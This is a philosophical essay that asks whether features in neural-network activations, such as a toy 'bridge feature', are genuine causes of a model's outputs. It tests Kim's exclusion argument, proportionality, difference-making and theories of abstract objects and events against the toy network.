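The exclusion argument requires two distinct possible causes of the same effect, and sometimes there is only one. If the feature is a single neuron, its feature value is h1, one of the two numbers in the activation. The feature value and the neuron's value are then the same thing, just as water and H₂O are, so they can't be competing causes of the answer.

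Kim thinks that many mental states can keep their causal powers in a similar way. Suppose that to be in pain is, by definition, to be in some state that injury causes and that causes wincing. Neuroscientists can then look for the state that fits this description, which Kim calls the *realizer* of pain. If they find it, a particular pain is simply that brain state on that occasion, and it has all the same effects. (Kim doubts that the felt quality of pain has a definition of this kind, but that problem does not arise for f, which has an exact definition.)

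For a feature f that is a direction in activation space, the idea is that f's being 5 in Tuesday's run and the activation h's being (3, 4) in that run are one event under two descriptions. They therefore don't compete as causes, and f's being 5 causes whatever h's being (3, 4) causes. The same holds for a unit of a sparse autoencoder, whose value is also a function of the activation, even if no later layer computes that value.

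This lets the instance be a cause, but Kim accepts that the general kind then has a weaker claim to be one. Pain might have very different realizers in humans and in other creatures, with different effects, so pain as a kind would be "causally heterogeneous". The toy feature has less of this problem, because the last layer treats (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) exactly alike. Kim says that if two realizers don't differ causally, there is no reason to count them as two. By that standard, the two activations count as one realizer with respect to the answer. In a large model, though, other components may read other directions, so activations with the same f could have different effects elsewhere.

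Identifying the instances also implies that irrelevant properties cause the output. The activation (3, 4) is an instance of f's being 5, but it is equally an instance of g's being 0 and of the activation's having length 5. If all of these are the same event, then g's being 0 caused the answer "yes", although the last layer's output doesn't depend on g. We want to know which of the activation's properties mattered. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, illustrates this with an example from Fred Dretske, in which a singer breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The shriek is a single event, but it broke the glass because of its pitch and loudness, not its meaning.

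The exclusion argument applies again once the question is about properties. Infinitely many activations have a feature value of 5, so having that value is a different property from being (3, 4). If being (3, 4) was enough to cause the answer, we still need a reason to think that having a feature value of 5 also helped cause it.

### Whether double causation is a problem

One could say that both properties were causes. Sider (2003) defends this sort of double causation in *What's So Bad about Overdetermination?*, a review of a book by Trenton Merricks. Merricks had argued that baseballs do not exist, because if they did, they would break windows that their atoms were already breaking. Sider thinks that both the ball and its atoms break the window, and looks for a good reason to object to this.

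One possible reason is that the atoms use up all the causation, leaving none for the ball. Sider replies that this treats causation as a kind of fluid, which no serious theory of causation does. Another is that constant double causation would be an incredible coincidence, as if every shooting victim had been hit by two gunmen who knew nothing of each other. But the ball and its atoms appear together because the atoms make up the ball. This reply is even stronger for f, because 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 must equal 5.

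Block discusses a more specific objection from Kim. If the mental cause were also sufficient, it should still have its effect when we remove the physical cause, and then a physical event would have no physical cause. Block replies that if Cain and Abel had eaten slightly different food for ten years, with the same proteins and carbohydrates but different individual molecules, Cain would still have strangled Abel and Abel would still have died. The physical cause would have involved different molecules. The same is true of the toy network. If we remove (3, 4) but keep f at 5, we get another activation, such as (5, 2.5), which is also sufficient for "yes", so f never has to act without an activation.

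One objection Sider takes seriously is that we have no reason to believe in a second cause if the first explains everything. This is not very worrying for f itself, since anyone who accepts h1, h2 and arithmetic has already accepted f. It is more serious for the claim that f is one of the units a network computes with. Sider notes that some philosophers think there is a property for every meaningful condition, while others recognise only the properties that account for real similarities or do causal work. Interpretability researchers use "feature" in a sense closer to the second view, since they would not need to search for features if every meaningful condition counted as one. So someone who claims that a network contains a particular feature needs better evidence than the fact that the feature, if it existed, would explain the output.

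Other philosophers are more troubled by double causation. Bernstein (2016), in *Overdetermination Underdetermined*, argues that distinguishing dependent causes from independent rock-throwers leaves most of the explaining still to do. Árnadóttir (2015), in *Overdetermination and Elimination*, points out that Kim's and Merricks's arguments both depend on the assumption that an effect can never have two sufficient causes, even when one depends on the other. According to *Overdetermination and causal connections* (2025), two causes of the same effect are a problem only when they have separate causal connections to it. By this test, f and h can both be causes without a problem, because f is connected to the answer only through h1 and h2. Someone on Kim's side could accept that there is only one connection and attribute it to h rather than f.

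Sider's defence removes an obstacle to calling f a cause, but it gives no reason to count f and exclude g, which depends on h just as strictly as f does. Sider admits that it is hard to say in general what distinguishes a second cause from a mere by-product, and thinks we can be sure there is a difference without an analysis of it. That may be fair for baseballs, but researchers who have to choose among millions of candidate features need a criterion.

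### If features lose their powers, so do neurons

The exclusion argument also counts against the activations themselves being causes. The number 3 in h1 is not a basic physical quantity, because different strings of bits can realise it. One chip might store it in 16 bits and another in 32. The bits on a given chip are sufficient to produce the answer, so the argument excludes the number 3 as a cause. But bits are not basic either, because a memory cell counts as holding a 1 over a range of voltages. By the same reasoning, the exact voltages exclude the bits, and the behaviour of the electrons excludes the voltages.

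The activations are not causally complete, because they can change through causes outside the weights and activations. If a stray particle flips a bit in memory, for example, h1 may jump from 3 to an enormous number. Kim says the same about minds and living things. A blow to the head can make someone lose consciousness, and radiation can make a cell mutate. So h is sufficient for the answer only as long as the hardware works as designed, and only physics could be complete without such exceptions. Anyone who uses the exclusion argument to move causal power from features to activations therefore has to explain why the argument should stop at activations rather than continue down to physics.

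Block presses this point against Kim by asking what happens if there is no bottom level. Physicists do not know whether the particles they now regard as elementary consist of smaller things, which consist of still smaller things, without end. If so, and if every level loses its causal powers to the level below it, it seems that nothing ever causes anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer who argues that the company owes no damages, because until physicists settle the matter it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death. Since this is obviously not an open question, Block concludes that the exclusion principle is false.

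Kim again uses identity to stop the draining. If being water just is being made of H₂O molecules, then water cannot lose its powers to H₂O. Kim suggests that a higher-level physical property can likewise be identical to a certain arrangement of smaller parts. Block objects that many properties have more than one such arrangement. Diamond and glass are both rigid, although diamond is a crystal and glass is not, and the conservation of angular momentum applies to both kinds of rigid body in the same way. Kim usually responds to such cases by splitting the property, here into one kind of rigidity for diamond and another for glass. Block sees no justification for that when the same law covers both. Kim answered Block in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation*, which also contains a revised exclusion argument.

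Neural networks support Block's argument. People routinely copy the same weights onto different chips and get the same answers, apart from small rounding differences. If we split "h1 is 3" into a 16-bit property and a 32-bit one, we would have to say that the two chips gave the same answer because of two unrelated properties, and it would be hard to see why the copy worked. But someone who concludes from this that the number 3 is a cause, whatever bits realise it, has given up the reason for denying that f is a cause. So the view that only activations are causes, and features are not, is unstable, at least if it rests only on the exclusion argument.

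### Red, scarlet and proportional causes

None of this gives a positive reason to prefer f to h as the cause of the answer. Stephen Yablo offered one for minds in 1992, with an example about a pigeon named Sophie. A trainer has taught her to peck at red targets and nothing else, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo says that she pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet. Scarlet is too specific, since she would have pecked at crimson as well, and "coloured" is too broad, since she ignores green. A good cause is *proportional* to its effect, which means that it contains just enough detail to account for the effect.

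In the toy network, the activation (3, 4) corresponds to scarlet. It leads to "yes", as does every other activation with f above 3, such as (5, 2.5) and (3.1, 4). "The feature value was above 3" is therefore proportional to the answer "yes", while "the activation was exactly (3, 4)" is too specific. "The feature value was above 0" is too broad, because (1, 1) has a feature value of 1.4 and gets a "no". Proportionality also provides the criterion that Sider's defence lacks. The fact that g is 0 is not proportional to the answer, because g can be 0 whether or not f is above 3.

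On Yablo's strong reading, "the scarlet caused the pecking" is false. If that were right, Kim's argument would be reversed, because the lower-level property would be the one excluded as a cause. But Woodward, in the post *Proportionality* (2021), agrees with an objection that Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober raised in 2012. Suppose a quantity Y depends on a quantity X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is in fact 3, it seems quite wrong to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6 merely because Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22. The toy network has the same structure, with (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) in place of 3 and 22, so it seems equally wrong to deny that h's being (3, 4) caused the "yes".

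Woodward's version of proportionality comes in degrees. A causal claim can assert a dependence that doesn't exist, as "Sophie pecked because the target was coloured" does, or leave out some of the dependence that does exist. "She pecked because it was scarlet" has the second fault but is still true. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends the strict version and argues that the supposed counterexamples rely on badly chosen variables.

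Woodward's version of proportionality seems to fit networks better, since the last layer does multiply the 3 and the 4 by its weights. But on this version h is still a cause, and f is only the more informative cause to cite. Someone who thinks that features explain outputs without producing them could accept that.

### Two conditions for making a difference

List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, give a more exact version of the idea that a higher-level cause can push out a lower-level one. They understand a cause as something that makes a difference, which takes two conditions:

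- If the cause were present, the effect would be present.
- If the cause were absent, the effect would be absent.

In the toy network, f being above 3 meets both conditions for the answer "yes", while the activation h being exactly (3, 4) meets only the first. If h had not been exactly (3, 4), it could easily have been a nearby value such as (3.1, 4), and the answer would still have been "yes". So the feature, not the exact activation, made the difference, even though the exact activation was sufficient.

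Weslake's *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion* separates two principles that are easy to confuse. The first is that if a lower-level property is sufficient for an effect, the higher-level property that depends on it is not a cause of that effect. The toy network is a counterexample to this principle if causes are difference-makers. The second is that a property and the lower-level property it depends on are never both causes of the same effect. Nothing so far contradicts this principle, since only f meets both conditions.

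List and Menzies say that whether exclusion holds is contingent, and a small change to the example makes it fail. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to choose between two passages, one of which produces (3, 4) and the other (1, 1). If h had not been (3, 4), it would have been (1, 1), and the answer would have been "no". The exact activation and f now both meet the two conditions, so both made the difference to the answer.

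Whether a network's features have this kind of causal independence therefore depends on what the activation would have been otherwise, which depends on the range of inputs considered. Kertész (2019) argues in *The chances of higher-level causation* that higher-level causes exclude lower-level ones much less often than List and Menzies claimed, and that causes at both levels can often coexist. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to their account and builds an alternative from Yablo's earlier work. Jäger doubts that the exclusion principle is false, even if causes are difference-makers.

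Kim could also reject the whole approach, because difference-making is a kind of dependence and the exclusion argument is about production. It does seem odd to say that the exact numbers the last layer multiplied were not a cause of the output. But List and Menzies show that the exclusion argument depends on a particular view of causation, not just on the fact that the activation was sufficient for the output.

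### When the effect is an exact number

So far the effect has been the answer "yes". But a language model produces a number, called a logit, for every token it might output next, and converts these logits into probabilities. Suppose the toy network outputs a logit of 2f instead of an answer. The activation (3, 4) then yields a logit of exactly 10. What caused the logit to be 10?

| Candidate cause | Sufficient for "yes" | Necessary for "yes" | Sufficient for a logit of 10 | Necessary for a logit of 10 |
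|---|---|---|---|---|
| h is exactly (3, 4) | yes | no | yes | no |
| f is exactly 5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| f is above 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| f is above 0 | no | yes | no | yes |

The proportional cause is now that f is exactly 5. "The feature is active", meaning that f is above 3, is too coarse, because it also covers a feature value of 4, which would give a logit of 8 rather than 10. The exact activation is still too specific, because the activation (5, 2.5) also gives a logit of 10.

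This result still favors the feature value as the cause, but a further change to the network can reverse it. If the network outputs two numbers, 2f and g, then the activation (3, 4) produces the output (10, 0), and no other activation does. The whole activation is then proportional to the output, and f alone is too coarse because it doesn't determine g. Real models are more like this one if the effect is the complete list of logits, because much in the activation besides one feature affects their exact values.

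Proportionality can therefore be judged only relative to a specified effect. Woodward, commenting on a post by Hitchcock in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, describes proportionality as capturing everything that a specified effect depends on. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, treat the choice of detail as a trade-off between a compressed description and an informative one. "The bridge feature was active" may be the right cause to cite for a model's mentioning San Francisco, but not for its giving the word a probability of 0.137. This makes it hard to use proportionality to show that features in general are causes and activations are not.

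### Experiments on lay intuitions

Kim claimed in 1998 that exclusion follows from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo (2021), in *Experiments on causal exclusion*, tested this claim on people recruited online in the United States. They asked about invented plants and rocks rather than minds because many people believe in souls, which would have complicated the test.

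In the plant story, lizards that eat a plant called a "yorgi" get arteritis, which in the story means small, harmless tears in the lining of their arteries. Some participants read that all yorgis consist of heavy alpha-molecules, which bump into the lining and crack it. Others read that some yorgis consist of alpha-molecules and others of beta-molecules, whose sharp edges tear the lining. In the second version, being a yorgi has more than one realizer, as does f's being above 3. A lizard then eats a yorgi made of alpha-molecules and gets arteritis. Did the plant cause the arteritis because it was a yorgi or because of its alpha-molecules?

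In the first experiment, 68 participants had to choose one answer. If people share Kim's intuition, they should favour the molecules more strongly when there are two kinds of yorgi. Instead, participants clearly favoured the molecules when there was one kind and had no significant preference when there were two.

A forced choice cannot show whether people think that one cause excludes the other, so the second experiment, with 322 participants, allowed them to say that both answers were true. It also varied the wording of the question. With two realizers, 59.6% accepted both answers when asked what "made the difference", 66.6% when asked what "caused" the effect, and 73.6% when asked what "physically produced" it. Only about a fifth gave the answer that fits Kim's view under any of the wordings. The result for "physically produced" is the biggest problem for Kim's view, because his argument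 is about production. Between 7.5% and 19.2% gave the answer that fits the opposite view, that the higher-level property excludes the lower-level one, and this answer was more common with two realizers than with one.

The third experiment, with 218 participants, is the most interesting for networks, because the effect also came in two forms. Arteritis could now consist either in stretched artery linings or in tiny holes, depending on the molecules. Participants answered one question about why the lizard got arteritis and another about why it got tiny holes. These are the percentages for the version with two kinds of yorgi:

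| Effect and wording | Only the molecules | Only being a yorgi | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arteritis, "made the difference" | 30.6 | 22.2 | 47.2 |
| Arteritis, "caused" | 24.3 | 18.9 | 56.8 |
| Arteritis, "physically produced" | 27.3 | 6.1 | 66.6 |
| Tiny holes, "made the difference" | 69.4 | 0.0 | 30.6 |
| Tiny holes, "caused" | 62.2 | 8.1 | 29.7 |
| Tiny holes, "physically produced" | 72.8 | 3.0 | 24.2 |

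People exclude the higher-level cause mainly when the effect is lower-level. Of the 60 participants who said that both properties were responsible for the arteritis, 36 said that only the molecules were responsible for the holes. These answers conflict with the claim in Kim's argument that a state can cause a higher-level effect only by causing whatever realises that effect on that occasion.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that an unintuitive view can still be correct. They also acknowledge that one of their screening questions, whether a yorgi is "nothing more than" an assemblage of molecules, may have put off people who think higher-level properties are something extra. People may also have different intuitions about networks than about plants. But the pattern is close to what proportionality predicts for the toy network, where f's being above 3 is a good candidate for the cause of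 a "yes" and a poor one for the cause of an exact list of numbers.

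## The view that features are abstract objects that cause through their instances

Some philosophers would deny that the feature and the activation are rival causes of the same effect, as the exclusion argument treats them. On their view, a feature is repeatable and has effects only through its instances. It would change an output through a particular activation, as a symphony moves an audience through a performance. This view comes from work on music, films and novels. Its defenders did not apply it to neural networks, but the parallel is close enough to test.

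### One feature with many instances

Suppose a thousand passages push the toy network's f above 3, some in one data centre on Tuesday and the rest in another on Wednesday, on different copies of the same weights. It is natural to say that one feature was active every time. That feature can't be identical to any single activation, for a reason Lin (2017) gives about music in *Time, Causation, and Abstract Objects*. A performance of Bach's *Goldberg Variations* can be rushed and a recording can be scratchy, but the composition can be neither. And if the composition were identical to each of its performances, the performances would all be identical to one another. Likewise, an activation on Tuesday and one on Wednesday happened in different buildings, so the feature they share can't be identical to both.

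Many philosophers of music conclude that a musical work is a type. *Types, Tokens, and Talk about Musical Works* (Dodd and Letts 2017) describes the work's instances as its performances, along with other sound-events that count as occurrences of it. In *Works of Music* (2007), which develops the theory at length, Julian Dodd says that a type is defined by the condition something must meet to be one of its instances. This condition is hard to state for a symphony, because a performance with a few wrong notes still counts. Dodd therefore allows badly formed instances, much as a polar bear with three legs is still a polar bear. By contrast, the toy feature has an exact condition, that f is above 3.

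Dodd also holds that types exist at all times, so composers discover their works rather than create them, though the discovery can be creative. By the same reasoning, the toy feature existed before training, which only produced a network that has instances of it. Lin thinks that artists do create their works, and concludes that an abstract object can at least be an *effect*.

The claim that abstract objects can be causes is more contentious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects*, philosophers generally suppose that they are causally inert. Dodd needs an exception because we seem to hear symphonies, and we can hear something only if it affects our ears. His solution, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that a work has effects *derivatively*, by being a type whose instances have them. On this view, if a screening of a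 film starts a riot, the film causes the riot because the screening does. Similarly, the bridge feature in the toy network caused Tuesday's "yes" because its instance in Tuesday's run did.

If causes are events, Dodd has to show that a type can take part in an event, as a stone takes part in a throw. Whether a type can do this depends on what events are.

### What three theories of events imply about features

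For Kim, an event is an object's having a property at a time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* writes this as [x, P, t] and gives two conditions:

- The event [x, P, t] exists if and only if the object x has the property P at the time t.
- [x, P, t] and [y, Q, t′] are the same event if and only if x and y are the same object, P and Q are the same property, and t and t′ are the same time.

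Tuesday's event could then be [the chip, having f above 3, noon on Tuesday], with the feature as the property in the middle.

By the second condition, this is not the same event as the chip's holding the activation (3, 4) at noon, because the properties differ. So anyone who wants to treat them as one event under two descriptions needs another theory of events, or an argument that the properties are the same. Critics complain that Kim's theory produces too many events. If Sebastian strolls leisurely through Bologna, his stroll and his leisurely stroll seem to count as two. Kim's main reply is that they are different but not entirely distinct, because the leisurely stroll includes the stroll. Kim also doubts that every property can make an event, and suggests starting with those that appear in the regularities of a scientific theory. This would favour f over an arbitrary direction, because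 "the answer is 'yes' when f is above 3" is a regularity of the network.

Dodd thinks that Kim's theory already allows abstract objects in events. On that theory, every event contains a property, so if properties are abstract, every event contains an abstract object. Juvshik (2018), in *Abstract Objects, Causal Efficacy, and Causal Exclusion*, objects that this confuses a property with its instance. The chip contains a particular instance of f's being above 3, which has a place and a date. The instance's effects are no reason to think that the property, which has no location, has effects too.

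A detail of Kim's theory supports Juvshik. An event happens only if the object has the property at the time. If f had been 1.4 at noon on Tuesday, the chip, the property and the time would all still have existed, but the event would not have happened. So a property does not have effects merely because it is one of an event's three components. Dodd is right, though, that the property determines which event it is. If we replace "having f above 3" with "having g equal to 0", we get a different event, which did not obviously cause the answer. The choice of property therefore matters for explaining the answer, but this is a weaker claim than that the property produced it.

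Davidson's events are much coarser than Kim's. Brutus killed Caesar by stabbing him, and Kim counted the killing and the stabbing as two events. Davidson counted one event with two descriptions, since this stabbing resulted in Caesar's death. On Davidson's view, whether one event caused another doesn't depend on how we describe them. "The bridge feature fired", "the activation was (3, 4)" and "these transistors switched" may all describe a single event in the hardware. If the switching of the transistors caused the answer, then so did the firing of the feature.

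Like identifying the feature's instance with the activation, this has the drawback that "g was 0" also names a cause of the answer. Davidson's theory doesn't specify which of the event's properties mattered.

Dodd has a separate argument that applies if Davidson's theory of events is right. Davidson's events have only spatial and temporal parts, so even a stone "takes part" in an event only metaphorically. Literally, the stone is just related to the event in some appropriate way. Dodd proposes that the relation of a type to its instance is also appropriate. Juvshik replies that this doesn't explain how the relation makes the type a cause. The proposal also seems to count far too many types as causes. The event in the chip is an instance of the type "bridge feature firing", but also of the type "event on a Tuesday", and nobody thinks the second type helped cause the answer.

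David Lewis holds that an event is a property of a region of space and time. Tuesday's event is a property of the region the chip occupied at noon. Lewis understands properties as sets, so on this theory causes are set-like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would then be disastrous to hold both that such sets are abstract and that abstract objects never cause anything.

This looks like the most promising of the three theories for Dodd, but it doesn't show that a repeatable feature can be a cause. A Lewisian event happens in only one region of any possible world, whereas the bridge feature has thousands of instances in the actual world. So even if Tuesday's event is an abstract object that causes something, it isn't the repeatable feature.

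### Whether derivative causation is really causation

None of these theories shows that a type takes part in events as a stone does, so it matters what Dodd means by "derivatively". Juvshik considers one explanation, drawn from Dodd's account of other statements about types. On that account, "the polar bear has four legs" means that any properly formed polar bear has four legs, not that an abstract object does. Dodd understands "the symphony has a long second movement" in the same way. If "the film caused a riot" also works this way, it is about screenings, and the film itself is not literally a cause. Dodd denies that causal statements work this way, but Juvshik finds no other explanation of derivative causation in the book.

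Dodd also appeals to ordinary speech, in which people say that films cause riots. But people also say "obesity caused his death", an example that Juvshik takes from Nicholas Wolterstorff. This is naturally read as saying that the man's own obesity killed him, and nobody concludes that obesity in general was a further cause. "The bridge feature caused the reply" similarly seems to mean that the reply was caused by one network's having a high value for that feature on one occasion.

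Juvshik thinks that even hearing a symphony doesn't require the symphony to be a cause. We see redness by seeing something red, and few people think that redness itself has to act on our eyes. Similarly, hearing a symphony could consist only in hearing a performance of it. Meléndez Gutiérrez also argues that the problem can be solved without claiming that musical works are audible. There is even less reason to treat features themselves as causes, because researchers learn about a feature by measuring its value in particular activations and do not seem to perceive anything beyond those instances.

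In Dodd's defence, derivative causation is not suspicious in itself. If causes are events, then stones also break windows only derivatively. Dodd makes a similar point about hearing: we hear a person by hearing the sounds they make, but we don't doubt that people are audible. Dodd needs an account of how any object can be a cause by way of an event. We could then check whether a type meets its conditions.

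### Friedell's argument from *Uncle Tom's Cabin*

Friedell (2019) offers such an account in *Abstracta Are Causal*, but first gives a simpler argument from the sentence "*Uncle Tom's Cabin* caused many Americans to support abolition." The sentence seems true. The novel is an abstract object, because it has no location, though its copies do. So some abstract objects have effects. Friedell claims only that the novel was a cause, not that it was the whole cause.

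An opponent has to say either that the sentence is false or that it is not really about the abstract novel. One reason to call it false is that only events are causes. If so, rocks don't break windows either, and Friedell concludes only that if ordinary objects are causes, some abstract objects are too. This conditional is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks a chip can cause an answer but a feature can't.

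The opponent might instead say that a cause must push, touch or pass energy to the thing it affects. Friedell answers with cases in which a cause only removes an obstacle. If I open a window and the rain ruins my television, I caused the damage, although I didn't touch the television or give it any energy. I can also kill a plant by not watering it. Similar cases are common in networks, where a value of zero can change an output by not cancelling another value.

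Another objection is that the physical copies of the novel were already sufficient for the effect. Friedell accepts that the effect had more than one sufficient cause and, like Sider, sees no problem with that. In Juvshik's version, the objection is that we have no reason to count the novel as a further cause. Friedell replies that the sentence seems true, which is a reason to believe it until someone defeats that reason.

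That reply is weaker for features. People talked about the effects of novels long before philosophers had theories about them, but researchers who say "the bridge feature caused the reply" may already assume some theory of causation, such as interventionism. So the fact that the sentence sounds true is not much evidence against a rival theory.

The other type of opponent accepts the sentence but paraphrases it. On this view, "*Uncle Tom's Cabin*" may refer to copies of the book, just as "the ham sandwich" refers to a customer when a waiter says "the ham sandwich forgot to pay". Friedell tests this with pronouns. The waiter can add "she won the lottery recently", about the customer, but not "it was delicious", about the sandwich. After the sentence about *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, we can add "it was the most popular novel of the century", but not "many of them have been lost", about the copies.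 So the title seems to refer to the novel itself.

The same test suggests that "the bridge feature" refers to something repeatable. "The bridge feature caused the reply; it is also active on photographs" is fine, but it would not be fine if the second half were "most of them lasted less than a millisecond." But Lin's examples suggest that this evidence is inconclusive, because words for works often switch between the work and its copies or performances. A critic who writes that a Mahler symphony dragged means the performance, and a stack of novels is a stack of bound volumes. "The novel on the top shelf changed American history" is about both a copy and a work. If one phrase can refer to both, a pronoun that refers to the work doesn't show that the work was the cause.

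### The rock and the idle hammer

Friedell's account of how objects cause things begins with the simple proposal that an object causes an effect if an event that involves the object causes the effect. This proposal counts too many objects as causes. Suppose Alia holds a hammer in one hand while she throws a rock at a window with the other. The event of her holding the hammer and throwing the rock caused the window to break, and the event involved the hammer, but the hammer didn't cause the window to break.

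So Friedell adds a condition about explanation. An object o causes an effect if and only if there is a true causal explanation of the form "E, because C" such that:

- E describes the effect, and C describes an event that causes it.
- The object o is involved in that event.
- C mentions o, and mentioning o adds to the value of the explanation.

"The window broke because Alia threw the rock at it" would be a worse explanation if it didn't mention the rock, so the rock is a cause. Adding "and held a hammer" wouldn't improve the explanation, so the hammer isn't a cause. The novel is also a cause by this test, because "many Americans supported abolition because they read *Uncle Tom's Cabin*" would be a much worse explanation if it said only that they had read something.

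The principle works well for features that are active but make no difference. Suppose researchers pair the direction u = (0.8, −0.6) with French text, and the passage with the activation (5, 2.5) is in French. Its value along u is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so the French feature is active. The bridge feature has a value of 5, and the answer is "yes". Someone might explain that the answer was "yes" because the passage activated the bridge feature and the French feature. We can drop the French feature from this explanation, like the hammer, and keep the bridge feature, like the rock, because the last layer would have given the same answer whatever the value along u.

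Because of this, the principle does better than Dodd's "appropriate relation". It counts the type "bridge feature firing" as a cause and rejects "event on a Tuesday", although Tuesday's event is an instance of both. But its criterion is what improves an explanation, which sounds more like a test for causal relevance than for causal efficacy. Someone who separates the two could accept all of Friedell's verdicts and say that they show only which objects are relevant to an effect. Friedell could answer that rocks have to pass the same test. The opponent then has to say what makes the rock efficacious and the feature merely relevant. The difference can't be that the rock touches the glass, if Friedell's case of the rain and the television is right. It could be that the rock is located where the event happens, but Friedell would ask why location should matter so much.

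### When a feature's effect is only the effect of a large vector

Friedell has another argument against replacing the novel with its copies. In his example, an earthquake throws copies of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* onto the head of someone who knows nothing about what is in them. The injury alone turns the victim against slavery, and the victim then persuades many Americans to support abolition. The copies caused people to support abolition, but the novel didn't. So the sentence about the novel can't just mean that its copies had this effect.

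Friedell's principle gives the right result here too. The books had their effect because they were heavy, so saying which novel they were copies of adds nothing to the explanation. An instance of a type can therefore have an effect that the type does not have, even derivatively. Dodd's formula is only that the type has effects through its instances, so it doesn't account for this.

Something similar can happen when researchers add a large vector to an activation. Suppose the toy network outputs an error message whenever its hidden activation is longer than 100. A researcher starts with the activation (1, 1), for which the network outputs "no", and adds vectors of different sizes, some along the feature direction v and some at right angles to it.

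| Change to (1, 1) | New activation | f | Length | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units along v | (3.4, 4.2) | 5.4 | 5.4 | yes |
| 4 units at right angles to v | (−2.2, 3.4) | 1.4 | 4.0 | no |
| 200 units along v | (121, 161) | 201.4 | 201.4 | error |
| 200 units at right angles to v | (−159, 121) | 1.4 | 199.8 | error |

With the small vectors, the direction makes the difference, since a push of 4 units changes the answer if it is along v but not if it is at right angles to v. With the large vectors, the output is an error either way. When the researcher adds 200 units along v, the feature has an extremely high value, and the event that causes the error is an instance of the feature. But the feature didn't cause the error, just as the novel didn't cause the change of heart after the earthquake. The same could be true when a language model produces gibberish after a very large push along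 its bridge direction. Researchers could test this by pushing equally hard in other directions.

The comparison is not exact. In the earthquake story, the novel's text and meaning don't matter, whereas in the table, the vector's direction doesn't matter to the error. Direction belongs to the vehicle, so even when a test like this shows that direction mattered, it doesn't show that the feature's content did.

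### Rosen's puzzle about numbers and theorems

If types can be causes by taking part in events, it is hard to deny that numbers can be too. Gideon Rosen gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. John is thinking about the Pythagorean theorem, you ask what is on his mind, and he tells you. One cause of his answer is the event of his thinking about the theorem. In that event John becomes related to the theorem in a certain way, just as a rock that hits a window becomes related to the glass. Yet we say that the rock caused the window to break and don't normally say that the theorem caused John to speak, and Rosen's puzzle is to explain this difference.

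Friedell sees no difference to explain. On Friedell's view, if a mathematician loses sleep over a new proof that π is irrational, π caused her to lose sleep. Friedell thinks similar arguments work for any abstract object, or at least any that people think about.

Friedell's principle has a stranger result for networks. Suppose again that the toy network outputs a logit of 2f. "The logit was 10 because the feature value was 5" is a good explanation, and it would be worse without the number 5. If 5 is also involved in the event, the principle implies that 5 helped cause the logit, although nobody was thinking about it. By the same reasoning, the number 20 helps to melt a fuse that carries 20 amps. But we could also describe the current as 20,000 milliamps, and then 20,000 would be the cause. It seems more sensible to say that the current melted the fuse and that both numbers are labels for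 it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia article makes a similar argument against treating sets as causes. If Peter and Paul together tip a balance, we could say that the cause is the set of the two men, the set of their molecules, or some more complicated set. There is no good way to choose, which suggests that it is a mistake to call any set the cause.

If an engineer rewrote the toy network to store f and g in place of h1 and h2, the feature direction would change from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), but every passage would still get the same answer. This is evidence against the idea that the direction v, as a mathematical object, causes anything. Nothing that matters to the answers has changed, so the pair (0.6, 0.8) seems to be a label for some property of the hardware. If a repeatable feature has effects, that property is a better candidate for their cause than the direction is.

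One answer to Rosen's puzzle is that concrete objects are the ones disposed to exercise causal powers. A rock is disposed to break glass, for example, whereas the Pythagorean theorem isn't disposed to do anything. When John starts to think about the theorem, he changes, but the theorem doesn't, except that someone is now thinking about it. His mental representation of the theorem, rather than the theorem itself, makes him speak.

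On this answer, the chip in the toy network is a cause, because it is disposed to produce a "yes" when it holds certain patterns of charge, but the pair of numbers is not. The answer doesn't settle whether a feature understood as a property can be a cause. The disposition belongs to the chip rather than the property, yet the chip produces a "yes" on this occasion and not on others because it has the property. It is also unclear what it means for an object to exercise a causal power if only events are causes.

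### Things as the basic causes

Baron-Schmitt (2024), in *Thing causation*, avoids that last question by taking things, rather than events, to be the basic causes. On this view, a thing causes another thing to do something, usually by doing something itself. For example, a bomb causes a building to collapse by exploding. The relation has four places, filled here by the bomb, its exploding, the building, and its collapsing. Baron-Schmitt argues that we can define causation between events in terms of this relation, but not the other way round.

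The main argument is about a man named Quinn, who shoves someone in a temple where roughhousing is a sacrilege. The victim falls because the shove is forceful, not because it is sacrilegious. If there was only one shove, as Davidson would say, then the sacrilegious shove caused the fall, and we can't express the difference just by saying which event caused which. Kim can express it by distinguishing two events, only one of which caused the fall. But if a priest gasps at the sacrilege, Kim has to say that one event caused the fall and another caused the gasp, whereas we would readily say that Quinn's shove caused both. Baron-Schmitt says more simply that Quinn caused the victim to fall by shoving him forcefully, and not by shoving him sacrilegiously.

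The effect can have the same complication. If the victim falls gracefully because of years of gymnastics, then Quinn caused him to fall but didn't cause him to fall gracefully. Likewise, a model's reply might mention San Francisco and be polite. An active bridge feature could account for the mention of San Francisco but not the politeness, even though both are properties of the same reply.

On this view, we can say that the chip caused the screen to show "yes" by having f above 3, and not by having g equal to 0. Baron-Schmitt mostly discusses things that *do* something, but allows that a thing can also cause another to be in some state by being in a state itself. The feature is not a cause here, because by "thing" Baron-Schmitt means a particular that exists in time, such as a person, a bomb or an atom, and explicitly excludes properties, facts and events. But the feature is still part of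 the causal relation, because it specifies the state by which the chip caused the answer.

Researchers who deny that features are causes because features are repeatable should also deny that models are causes. Many computers can run Claude 3 Sonnet at once, just as they can run the toy network. If repeatable things can't be causes, then neither the model nor the feature literally causes the reply, and a particular computer does.

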